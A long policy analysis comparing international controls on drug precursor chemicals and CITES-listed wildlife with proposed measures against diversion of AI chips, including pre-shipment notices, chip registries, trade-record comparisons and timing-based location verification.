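The INCB's best-known recent success came in March 2025, when authorities used PEN Online to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl ingredient. The chemical had been on Table I only since 3 December 2024. Before then, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to send a notice, so the listing probably mattered as much as the platform. The UN Information Service announcement doesn't name the exporting or importing country or explain what made officials suspicious, so it is hard to know whether the notice exposed the scheme or police already had doubts about the order and used the notice to stop it.

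The INCB describes a failure in much more detail. In January 2024, France sent notice through PEN Online of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. The exporter and importer both appeared to be new to the trade, the amounts were large, and other countries had already seen suspicious pseudoephedrine orders for Libya. After the INCB made inquiries, Libyan officials found that the import permit was forged and objected on the platform before France's deadline.

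By then France had released the goods. Its officials had received an email, supposedly from someone at Libya's health ministry, saying that the order was legitimate. The chemicals never reached Libya, and nobody has found a record of them leaving the European Union. The INCB believes someone diverted them within the EU.

Most of the system worked. The notice went out, the INCB spotted the warning signs, and the importing government checked its records and replied in time. But the French authorities mistakenly relied on a message sent outside PEN Online. A rule that they may release goods early only after a reply through PEN Online would have closed that gap with little extra effort. The notice did at least lead to the discovery of the loss, since Libya had no other reason to look for a shipment that was never going to arrive.

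Notices also don't stop diversion within a country, because they cover only international trade. Most seized potassium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, came from the country where police found it. Sales between members of a common market such as the EU don't count as international trade either, so a precursor can cross several national borders without a notice.

### Does the country need that much?

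An official reading a notice needs a way to judge whether half a ton is too much. For four chemicals used to make amphetamine-type drugs, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, governments can give the INCB an estimate of their annual legitimate requirements, meaning how much their lawful industry needs to import. An exporting government can add a proposed shipment to those already notified and compare the total with the estimate. Libya had no legitimate need for ephedrine or pseudoephedrine as a raw material, so on this test the entire French shipment was excessive.

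The test depends on accurate estimates, and many are poor. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one, but only 84 countries and territories had updated or reconfirmed any since the previous year's report. More than 45 had estimates over ten years old. Several had declared needs far above anything they imported. An outdated estimate that is too high can stay in place for years, leaving room for diversion, because it doesn't hold up legitimate orders and draw complaints as a low one does.

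Romania's declared need for raw ephedrine rose from 1 ton in 2021 to more than 8 tons in 2022. Police in four countries then broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine from a Romanian company's medicines, which the company had designed to make the precursor easy to extract. Romania afterwards cut its declared need to zero. The INCB thinks the company's orders may explain the spike. If so, officials had counted the traffickers' demand as legitimate need, and any exporter who checked an order against Romania's estimate would have found it well within the limit.

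Nobody has to declare such a figure for acetic anhydride or fentanyl ingredients, so officials have to judge the size of an order from past trade and what they know about the buyer.

### When silence stops the shipment

Since October 2022 the INCB has also run PEN Online Light, a voluntary version for chemicals outside the treaty's lists. Any agency that regulates such chemicals can join, which helps where the drug control authority has no power over them. By November 2024, 15 exporting governments had sent almost 1,700 notices through it to 66 countries and territories, and recipients had objected to about 13 per cent. Most objections concerned caustic soda, acetic acid and GBL (an industrial solvent), which were also among the chemicals most often notified.

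Shipment size is a weak sign of diversion for these chemicals, because a drug laboratory buys very little compared with ordinary trade. In 2024 the voluntary system tracked a little over 700 shipments totalling more than 136,000 tons, an average of roughly 190 tons. The system is probably more useful for showing officials which companies trade in these chemicals, since many of them are not licensed or registered as precursor dealers.

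China has gone further for some destinations. In May 2024 it added 24 unlisted chemicals to those that need a non-objection letter before export to certain countries. If the importing government issues the letter, as the name suggests, the shipment can no longer go ahead when that government doesn't reply. In November 2025 China also began requiring export licences for 13 fentanyl precursors bound for the United States, Mexico or Canada, according to MLex's *China tightens export controls on fentanyl precursors* (2025).

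For Appendix I species, CITES has always required the exporting country to be satisfied that the importing country has granted a permit before issuing its own. If the specimen is a live animal, the importing country must first be satisfied that the recipient can house and care for it, which is one of the few times CITES officials look closely at the buyer. Under the treaty text, CITES (1973), the export permit is then valid for six months. According to a CITES resolution, permits issued after specimens have left can seriously obstruct an importing country's efforts to confiscate illegal specimens.

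The main reason not to require positive consent for every precursor shipment is probably that some notices go unread. If recipients still ignored 15 per cent of about 34,000 notices a year, about 5,000 shipments would stall, nearly all of them presumably lawful. CITES can accept such delays because it already bans most commercial trade in wild Appendix I specimens. Morphine and the most tightly controlled psychotropic medicines also need an import authorisation before export, and the INCB reports very little diversion of these. But these medicines also have binding limits and far fewer licensed buyers, so the low diversion can't all be credited to the permit rule.

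A second permit doesn't help if nobody checks that it is genuine. The Libyan order, for example, came with an import permit. For medicines, the INCB now offers a system for governments to exchange authorisations electronically, so exporting officials no longer have to trust a document supplied by the buyer.

### Notices for AI chips

CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips, and argued that BIS could do this under its existing powers. Covering ownership transfers would go beyond the precursor system because it would include sales within a single country. Precursor notices go to the importing government, but Beijing has no interest in stopping shipments of Nvidia servers on Washington's behalf, so BIS has to review the chip notices and raise objections itself.

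BIS could stop a sale if sellers had to file notice and wait before shipping, but notice filed afterward would only help it trace the chips. The agency has run such a procedure before. A notice in the Federal Register (2008) describes a form that exporters filed with BIS, after which they could ship if no US agency objected within eleven days. BIS expected about 215 filers to spend 58 minutes each, or 208 hours a year in total. Chip sales would produce far more forms, but an hour of paperwork is a trivial burden on a server order worth millions of dollars. Reading the forms would be the larger expense, and CNAS already considers BIS under-resourced.

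On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a permit, effective immediately. It relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for goods not yet on the country's control list. The provision requires traders to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry presented the permit requirement as a stopgap while it considered adding the chips to the list. An exporter who plans to divert servers is unlikely to report a suspicion about their own customer, so the rule works better if officials require a permit for every shipment, as the announcement implies.

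To see how these rules would work together, suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 100 servers, each with eight H200s, to a cloud company in Malaysia. Three months later, the cloud company sells them to a Malaysian trading firm, which ships them to a reseller in a third country, and the reseller sends them to China.

| Step | Rules in force in December 2026 | What a notice to BIS would add | Would officials have reason to step in? |
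| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan to the Malaysian cloud company | BIS licence, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or parent | Little, because BIS has already reviewed most such sales | Only if the buyer looks false or the order too large |
| Cloud company to trading firm, inside Malaysia | US law applies, but BIS gets no routine report; Malaysia's export rule does not apply | The name of the new owner | Yes, because a firm with no data centre now owns 800 chips |
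| Trading firm to the third country, declared as servers | Malaysian permit | A second report on the same chips | Yes, because they are leaving three months after arrival |
| The same journey, with the servers declared as something else | The same, but the firm does not apply | Nothing, because the firm does not file | No |
| Third country to China | BIS licence, with a presumption of denial | Nothing, because the reseller does not file | No |

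BIS could apply a version of the annual requirements test to the first sale. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100 of them need about a megawatt before cooling. If the cloud company has rented only 200 kilowatts of data centre space, it can't run most of what it has ordered. Power contracts are harder to inflate than a ministry's estimate of national need. But the test would miss a company with a real data centre that orders more servers than it installs, or that installs them and later removes them. BIS would also need to total orders across suppliers, because a company could use the same megawatt to justify orders from three manufacturers.

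The resale inside Malaysia and the declared export look suspicious mainly in light of the original sale, since trading firms routinely export servers. Malaysian officials might see only that export, and the Taiwanese manufacturer knows only its own customer. BIS would have to hold all the notices and match the serial numbers, which it could do only if the form required them. The French shipment supports giving one office this job, because the INCB, which could see traders and orders across many countries, picked out the two newcomers. Unlike the INCB, BIS could use serial numbers and hold goods, although it would still need Malaysian help to stop a container in a Malaysian port.

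The mislabelled shipment is the hardest to deal with. A trading firm willing to pass servers off as tea or toys will also skip the notice before shipment. It might also skip the notice of its purchase and persuade the cloud company to do the same. BIS would then receive no warning, and its records would still list all 800 chips in the cloud company's data centre until somebody checked.

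## What do trade records reveal, and where do they fail?

BIS has no register of chip holders, so reporters and officials usually have to trace diverted chips through records kept for other purposes, as happened in Shanghai in late November 2026.

*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Reporters found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the 72-chip system, matched them to a sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte doesn't know how the system got from Malaysia to China, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

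Days earlier, Reuters had reported on Chinese central bank records in which companies linked to Huang pledged up to $270 million of AI equipment as collateral for financing, much of it registered at the same site. Lenders want such records to be accurate because they may have to repossess the equipment. The export controls produced less documentation. Gigabyte had its own sales record and, if it followed its usual practice, a written promise from the customer not to divert the servers.

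### What governments and companies write down

Governments report on precursors to the INCB each year on form D, due by 30 June of the following year. Estonia's return for 2024, the State Agency of Medicines' *Form D* (2025), follows the standard layout. Part one covers seizures, thefts, stopped shipments and methods of diversion, part two covers legal trade and needs, and part three lists the responsible authorities. Estonia reported seizing four millilitres of one amphetamine ingredient.

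Form D gives national totals. An analyst can learn how much acetic anhydride a country's police seized and where they think it came from, but not which company sold it. Governments can also volunteer figures on legal trade, which the INCB keeps confidential. By November 2024, 109 governments had done so, according to the INCB.

Public customs statistics don't show trade in newer chemicals separately. The fentanyl ingredients 4-piperidone, 1-boc-4-piperidone and norfentanyl all fall under a single international customs code, along with many ordinary compounds. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has asked for separate codes for newly listed chemicals, but the next edition of the code list isn't due until 2028.

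National records can be much more detailed. In the United States, firms that deal in listed chemicals must record the parties, quantity and date of each regulated sale and keep the record for two years. The Drug Enforcement Administration sees these records mainly when it inspects a firm or the firm reports a suspicious order.

Shops that sell cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which methamphetamine makers can extract, must also check the buyer's identity and log each sale. A logbook in one pharmacy can't show that the customer has already bought from five others. The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) links pharmacies in the states that use it. The pharmacist enters the sale before handing over the medicine, and the system adds up the customer's recent purchases at all linked pharmacies and warns the pharmacist if the new total would exceed the legal limit.

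NPLEx therefore works while the seller can still refuse, which is its main advantage over a form that arrives a year later. It checks identities, though, and has no information about purposes. A methamphetamine maker can recruit twenty people who each buy a legal amount, or supply them with false identity cards, and every entry in the log will look normal. (Whether the purchase limits reduced methamphetamine use is a separate question.)

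CITES requires each member state to record the names and addresses of exporters and importers, the permits it grants, and the species and quantities traded. Governments leave out the names when they summarise these records in their annual reports. UNEP-WCMC, a UN biodiversity centre, compiles the reports into the CITES Trade Database, which goes back to 1975 and is free to download. The database has separate columns for the quantities reported by the exporting and importing countries. Seizures go into a separate annual report on illegal trade, for which CITES (2025) circulated revised guidelines.

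For AI chips, the nearest equivalent is the electronic filing that US exporters make before a shipment leaves. It lists the parties, the type of goods, the value and the destination, but not the chips' serial numbers. Exporters must keep the supporting papers for five years. The filing covers only goods leaving the United States, so a server that a Taiwanese factory builds and sends to Malaysia does not appear in it.

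| Record | What one entry covers | Who holds it | When officials get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form D | One country's yearly total for a chemical | INCB | Up to 18 months after the event |
| US chemical sales record | One sale | The seller | On inspection, or if the seller reports a suspicious order |
| NPLEx | One retail purchase | A shared system for participating states | Before the sale |
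| CITES annual report | Trade in one type of product between two countries | National authorities and a public database | Up to 22 months after the event |
| US export filing | One shipment from the United States | US government | Before departure |

Even perfect export filings would record only shipments, not current holdings. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, while Nvidia's own inspection catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The import records couldn't show where the other roughly 50,000 were. Megaspeed was still trying to account for all its restricted chips in November 2026, when it announced an audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

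### Who fails to report

Only 81 of the 191 parties to the 1988 convention filed form D for 2023 by the deadline. By 1 November 2024 the number had risen to 115, about 60 per cent. Of the governments that still had not filed, 14 had submitted nothing for five years and another 26 for ten years or more.

Many of the forms that arrived left out the information most useful for stopping diversion. Only 33 governments described how traffickers had obtained chemicals or made drugs. Nine reported stopped shipments, most of them apparently for administrative reasons. The INCB also knew of suspicious shipments that governments had stopped but not reported.

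Some of the countries missing from the data are important. Peru, one of the world's main coca growers, had sent no form for 2023. Libya had sent none for at least a decade, although its officials answered the INCB in time about the forged ephedrine permit. A government may well answer an urgent question about one shipment but never compile its annual statistics.

The closest CITES comparison is with governments that repeatedly fail to file annual reports, which are due by 31 October of the following year. If a country misses three in a row without a good reason, the treaty's Standing Committee can recommend that other members stop trading listed species with it. CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2025) lists five countries under such a recommendation and seven more that had missed three in a row. These 12 persistent non-filers compare with 40 for form D, even though the form D count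 includes only governments that missed five years.

Nine of those 12 countries are also among the INCB's 40. The same mostly small or poor states are failing to report under two unrelated treaties run by different ministries, which suggests a shortage of staff more than a wish to hide anything. But a staff shortage can't be the whole explanation. Antigua and Barbuda, Eritrea, the Gambia and Guinea, none of which had filed form D for at least five years, all sent CITES their overdue reports within 60 days when they faced a trade suspension.

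The number of missing reports is also a poor guide to how much trade is missing from the records. Cameroon, a large timber exporter, at one point owed CITES its plant trade data for 2017 to 2022, and later supplied the data for 2018 to 2020. Missing data from Cameroon would distort the figures for African hardwood far more than missing data from Samoa, although each counts as one country.

### When a permit counts as a shipment

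A complete CITES report can still mislead, because some governments report the permits they issued and others report the goods that crossed the border. Exporters often request permits for more than they ship, and sometimes ship nothing, so reports based on permits can overstate trade.

Suppose a country issues an export permit for 1,000 python skins in November, and the exporter ships 600 of them the following February. The exporting government reports permits, so it records 1,000 skins in the first year. The importing government reports arrivals, so it records 600 in the second. An analyst comparing the two records would find that they don't match in either year and that 400 skins seem to be missing overall.

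Estimates of total trade go wrong too. A common method uses the larger of the two reported quantities for each year, in case a country failed to report. Here it gives 1,000 skins for the first year and 600 for the second, a total of 1,600, when the real trade was 600. The method therefore overstates trade wherever governments report permits rather than actual trade.

Differences in units cause similar trouble. One government may count skins while its trading partner weighs them, or one may list garments and the other pieces of leather. The INCB's Form D handles this better, with a standard unit for each chemical and a table for converting kilograms to litres. Governments must also write "zero" on the form if they had no seizures and "unknown" if they don't have the figure, whereas a blank in the CITES database could mean no trade, no report or a report that put the shipment under another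 heading.

### Comparing two records of the same trade

Analysts look for false or missing records by comparing one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports. This method, known as mirror statistics, is useful because a smuggler who lies to one customs service may have no reason to lie to the other.

The best-known comparison of wildlife trade records is a 2005 paper by Arthur Blundell and Michael Mascia, *Discrepancies in reported levels of international wildlife trade*. It compared US data reported under CITES with US customs data and found large differences for every group of species in every year. In 2000, the CITES figure for live coral imports was 376 per cent higher than the customs figure, while the customs figure for conch exports was 5,202 per cent higher than the CITES figure.

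Blundell and Mascia compared two sets of records from one country, so foreign fraud can't account for a mismatch of that size. Part of the mismatch may come from differences in categories, since a customs code for conch can include species that CITES doesn't list. Their result is strong evidence that at least one set of records was badly wrong or measured something else, but only weak evidence of smuggling. Specialists in CITES data, including Janine Robinson and Pablo Sinovas in 2018, have since warned that analysts can easily misread the data if they ignore how governments report it.

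Records of ordinary trade between large economies can match much more closely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* puts the cumulative difference between Chinese and American records of China's exports to the United States at 1.3 per cent for 2018 to 2024. The article cautions that this total conceals a good deal, but the figure gives some idea of how closely the records of two competent customs services can agree across all goods.

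Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, more than six times the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

Several innocent explanations are possible, and they differ a lot in how much they could explain:

- Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters usually don't. For something as valuable as a server this adds a few per cent, so it can't account for much here.
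- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Over a two-year total, this effect should also be small.
- An importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it thinks they are going. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a Hong Kong distributor that sends them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia. This could be large.
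- Malaysia may leave out goods that only pass through its ports or free zones, while China names Malaysia as the source. This could be large as well.
- The two customs services may put the same machine under different codes, for example as computer parts in one country and a complete server in the other.

An analyst can partly test the Hong Kong explanation by adding in Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and checking how much of the gap closes. The last explanation is harder to judge, because an honest difference over codes and a smuggler's false declaration look the same in the totals.

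Malaysian customs has found false declarations of this kind. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components", with Malaysia listed as a transit stop (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Officials later intercepted another shipment labelled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for another place in Asia that officials didn't name. If a Chinese importer declares such servers truthfully, China's figure rises but Malaysia's doesn't.

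The $3.2 billion gap is probably too large to be only a bookkeeping matter, but it can't all be read as smuggled chips, because the customs category for servers also includes machines with no AI chips. As an upper guess, Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case with about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But Epoch says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so if importers declared what they paid, the estimate falls to between 90,000 and 120,000.

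The gap doesn't set a minimum either, and it would miss any shipment that both exporter and importer mislabelled, or that reached China through another country. C4ADS (2026), the research group that found the 50 diverted shipments in open trade records, traced them through Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia. Investigators can follow up individual records like these, while national totals cover far more of the trade but don't identify buyers.

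Trade data are no better at showing how many chips stayed in Malaysia. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded server exports from its imports would overstate the computing power in its data centres if some exports were mislabelled, and more smuggling would make the overestimate larger.

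### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry would replace these totals with an entry for each numbered chip, listing its holder, location and transfers. Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, proposed that BIS run such a registry. Makers would register high-end chips at manufacture, and holders would report each time they transferred a chip to another organisation.

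Registering new chips looks fairly easy. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market at the time, so Convergence Analysis expected BIS to deal with only two or three companies. Registering transfers is harder. US law already makes American organisations report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale between themselves. It proposed extending the foreign direct product rule and denying American supplies, including future chips, to anyone who didn't comply. It expected allied governments to object to that much American surveillance, and thought BIS would need more money from Congress to enforce a registry.

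In 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres. Once BIS has vetted an operator, suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each order. In return, the operator must keep an inventory log of its controlled chips and let officials review it. BIS can compare that log with what suppliers say they delivered, which it could not do with import data alone. But the programme is voluntary, so a company that plans to divert chips can choose not to apply.

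For resale, it would make sense to require both the seller and the buyer to report the serial numbers of the chips that changed hands. BIS would then have mirror statistics for every chip, without the problems of price, units and customs codes that make the Malaysian gap hard to interpret. The seller should remain the registered holder until the buyer confirms delivery. Otherwise the registry would record intended transactions as completed ones, as happened with CITES.

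A registry needs to track repairs with the same care. Suppose a chip fails and the operator returns it under warranty. The manufacturer sends a replacement with a new serial number, then refurbishes the old chip and sells it to someone else. The operator still has the same number of chips, so a registry that tracked only totals would miss all of this. An operator could also report a working chip as faulty, receive a second one and sell the first, unless the repair centre has to confirm which chip it received.

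A diversion is probably easier to hide by reporting the chip as scrapped, because nobody expects to see it again. If, for illustration, 2 per cent of chips failed permanently each year, owners of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would write off about 400,000 annually. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 was 480,000. False scrap reports could conceal large-scale smuggling without making the overall failure rate look unusual. A registry could require a licensed recycler to record the serial number of each chip it destroys, although BIS would then have to trust the recycler.

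### Which failures would a registry inherit?

Serial numbers would fix many of the faults in CITES and precursor data, but they wouldn't make chip holders report. Some would be slow or careless, like the governments that don't send form D. If the largest cloud companies reported properly, the registry could account for most chips and still have little data on small buyers. One of the two smuggling routes in CNAS's model depends on those buyers.

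A registry that records only transfers would also miss secret sales, as notices before shipment do, because the seller files nothing. To address this, BIS could require every holder to confirm its full list of serial numbers at fixed intervals, such as every six months, and treat a missed confirmation as a reason to investigate. A dishonest holder could still confirm chips it no longer has, so BIS would also need inspections or location verification to check these declarations.

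A registry of holders and places would also not record who uses the chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If a Chinese company rents a chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip's registry entry could still be accurate. To cover rental, BIS would need data centres to report their customers, and a reported customer might be a shell company. NPLEx has the same limitation, since its record of who bought the medicine can be correct even when the buyer hands the boxes to someone else.

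BIS would also have to decide who could see the data. Companies treat the size and location of their clusters as commercial secrets, so BIS would probably keep the registry confidential, as the INCB does with trade figures. Confidentiality would make errors harder to find. Outside researchers know so much about the faults in CITES data largely because they can download it. BIS could publish national totals and let independent auditors check samples of individual entries.

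In the Shanghai case, a registry would have named the last organisation to accept responsibility for the 72-chip system. If that was still Gigabyte's Malaysian customer, BIS could have demanded to see the system or be told where it went. If the customer had reported a sale, BIS would have known which company to question next. But unless BIS had checked the entry earlier, it would still have needed the Chinese documents to learn that anything was wrong.

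## Can individual items be marked and located?

A registry entry is useful only if BIS can match it to one physical object and find that object. CITES members have individually marked some goods since the 1990s, long enough to show where marks help or fail.

### Tags on skins

A CITES resolution requires every raw or tanned crocodile, alligator or caiman skin in international trade to carry a tag. The tag must lock permanently and survive the heat and chemicals of a tannery. It shows the country, the species, a serial number and, where relevant, the year of harvest. The permit lists the same details, so a customs officer can open a crate and check the tags against the permit.

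A dealer with a permit for 500 untagged skins could ship 500 this month and, if nobody cancels the permit, another 500 next month. If tags are required, the second shipment would need 500 duplicate tags. An officer who finds an untagged skin also has grounds to hold it without first working out where the animal came from.

Traders still move more than a million crocodilian skins a year. Crocodile specialists generally believe that poached skins make up a much smaller part of the trade than they did in the 1970s and 1980s. Tags may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested their effect separately from that of other changes. Farms and ranches began to supply large numbers of legal skins over the same decades, which made poaching less profitable. A fairly small group of tanneries also buys most of the valuable skins and can refuse any that lack a tag.

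The tag lasts only until a manufacturer cuts up the skin. A finished handbag doesn't need one.

### Labels on caviar

CITES members label caviar containers because they cannot tag individual eggs. The label must be impossible to remove intact or move to another container. Its code gives the species, whether the fish was wild or farmed, the country of origin, the year, the processing plant and a lot number. A company that repacks caviar into smaller jars has to register with its government and apply new labels.

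Unlike the skin tags, caviar controls have had a before-and-after test. Doukakis and colleagues bought caviar in the New York area and used DNA to check whether it was the species the seller had named (*Testing the Effectiveness of an International Conservation Agreement*, 2012). They found that 19 per cent of 95 samples from 1995 and 1996, before CITES covered all sturgeon, were mislabelled, compared with 10 per cent of 90 samples from 2006 to 2008.

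That is a drop from about 18 samples to 9. With numbers this small, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twelve. The difference between online sellers and shops is harder to attribute to chance, because all the mislabelled caviar in the later sample came from the 49 online purchases and none from the 41 shop purchases.

The result can't be credited to labels alone, because export permits and quotas, a 2005 US ban on most beluga caviar and the growth of fish farming all came between the two samples. The test also can't distinguish a poached sturgeon from a legal one. It used mitochondrial DNA, which identifies an animal's species or, in a hybrid, only the mother's species, because animals inherit this DNA from their mothers.

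Arne Ludwig and colleagues came closer to answering that question in a 2023 *Current Biology* study of the lower Danube. They collected 149 samples of caviar and sturgeon meat in Bulgaria, Romania, Serbia and Ukraine, from shops, markets, restaurants, fish farms and online sellers. They tested the samples' DNA and measured isotopes, which differ between wild and farmed fish because they live in different water and eat different food. Of the samples, 21 per cent came from wild sturgeon, which those countries protect from fishing. Another 29 per cent broke CITES or other trade rules, for example by giving the wrong species or country.

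About half the Danube samples were therefore illegal, compared with 10 per cent mislabelled in New York. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that labelling got worse. The Danube markets are also next to the fishery, so a fisherman can sell an unlabelled jar to a local restaurant without it passing through customs or a registered packing plant.

New York's caviar shops also had a commercial reason to get the label right, because a customer who pays for beluga and gets paddlefish loses money. A company buying banned servers in Shenzhen knows what it is getting and wants it anyway, so chip controls can't rely on the final buyer to reject mislabeled goods. They need a mark that officials can check without the buyer's help.

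### Why a chemical can't carry a serial number

A numbered seal can identify a drum of acetic anhydride but not the liquid inside it. Suppose a factory pours 20 tonnes from one supplier into a storage tank that already holds 100 tonnes from two others. A drum filled from that tank contains a mixture of all three suppliers' product, so if it is stolen, the liquid can't be traced to a single supplier. A tracer chemical wouldn't help much, because one that survives processing may contaminate medicines and other lawful products, while one that doesn't can't be detected in illegal drugs made with the chemical.

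Investigators can instead use forensic profiling, which infers a drug's history from its impurities and isotope ratios. Japanese police scientists showed in 2004 that carbon and nitrogen isotopes in methamphetamine could indicate whether the ephedrine used to make it came from plants or an industrial process. For cocaine, Mallette and colleagues (2016) used isotopes and traces of other plant compounds to assign samples to one of 19 coca-growing regions in South America.

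Profiling can link two drug seizures to one source, or show that drug makers have changed ingredients. But it works only after someone has seized the drug, and it needs reference samples for comparison. It also usually points only to a type of source or a region, while a regulator trying to stop the next diversion needs the name of the company that lost the chemicals.

### A key inside the chip

Chips are much easier to identify, because each one can carry a mark that nobody can peel off. A printed serial number, like a label on a tin, can be copied or put on something else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using printed numbers as a quick screen and then confirming a chip's identity electronically.

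The electronic check uses a secret key stored in the chip and a matching public key held by the manufacturer. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the server uses the public key to verify the signature. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply won't work. This process is called attestation, and modern AI chips already support it.

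Attestation shows which chip replied but not where it is. Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate it because the signals rarely get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative is to time how long the chip takes to reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls.

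Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore challenges a chip and receives a valid reply 2 milliseconds later. The signal had to go out and back in that time, so it had at most 1 millisecond each way:

200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

The chip is therefore within 200 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would rise only to 300 kilometres. Because the chip takes time to compute its answer and the cable may bend, the true distance is less than the limit.

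A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which is consistent with a location anywhere within 4,000 kilometres of the server, including much of China. The server can repeat the challenge a hundred times and use the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to rule out a distant location.

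The servers also have to be close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip in Guangxi could reply to a server in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds. If a server near the data centre gets a reply within half a millisecond, the chip can be at most 50 kilometres away.

Researchers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia is developing its own version, which uses delays between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about the price of 400 H200s. It doesn't include the staff needed to investigate suspicious results, who may well cost more than the servers.

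### What a timed signal misses

A chip in a crate can't respond to timed signals, so this method provides no information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many smugglers divert them. Timed signals also can't locate a chip that the operator has disconnected from outside networks, or one that nobody has switched on.

A smuggled chip will probably never report its location, or will report from Malaysia for a few months and then stop, rather than report from Shanghai. BIS would have to treat missing reports as a reason to investigate, much as China now withholds certain chemical shipments until the importing government replies. BIS would also need a list of the chips that should be reporting, which is why supporters usually pair location checks with a registry.

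A missing reply would have been a useful warning about the 72-chip system in Shanghai, which Gigabyte had sold to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. If BIS had expected a first reply within, say, three months of delivery, it could have started asking questions in early 2026.

Some chips would be silent for legitimate reasons, since new data centres often wait months for power and chips break. Breakage is probably the smaller problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or roughly five chips. If that rate is typical, an operator that reported 10 per cent of its chips dead would stand out. Power delays would be harder to distinguish from diversion, because in both cases a large order arrives and no chip comes online.

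US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker works during the weeks in transit when the chip can't respond, and it doesn't depend on the buyer's cooperation. But it follows the box or server that holds it, so it stops being useful once someone removes it. Agents also need a reason to pick a shipment and a chance to open it. Trackers are good for building a criminal case against a suspected buyer, but BIS couldn't use them to find out what share of all exports goes missing.

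### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips. Feldgoise described it in his interview with Tavenner. It assesses five categories of method on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The table shows the study's verdicts alongside the effectiveness ratings that Avellar and Grunewald gave to similar methods.

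| Method | CSET: meets all four criteria? | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection, where the holder sends in a chip | No, falls short on security | High |
| Video inspection | No, falls short on security | Medium |
| Inventory management software | No, falls short on security | Not rated |
| Geolocation by timed signals | Yes | High |
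| Geolocation by satellite or by network connections | No, falls short on security | Not rated |

They disagree most about mail-in inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If an operator has secretly sold 200 of its 1,000 chips, a random request for ten has about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the sold chips. As CSET points out, the holder chooses what to send, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that someone might send a replica or a relabelled chip. Embassy staff could detect many of these substitutes by powering up the chip and checking its key, though few embassies have the equipment. The scheme also suits older servers better than Nvidia's 72-chip systems, where an operator can easily remove only a whole tray of several chips.

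CSET then compared timed signals with physical inspection. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection.
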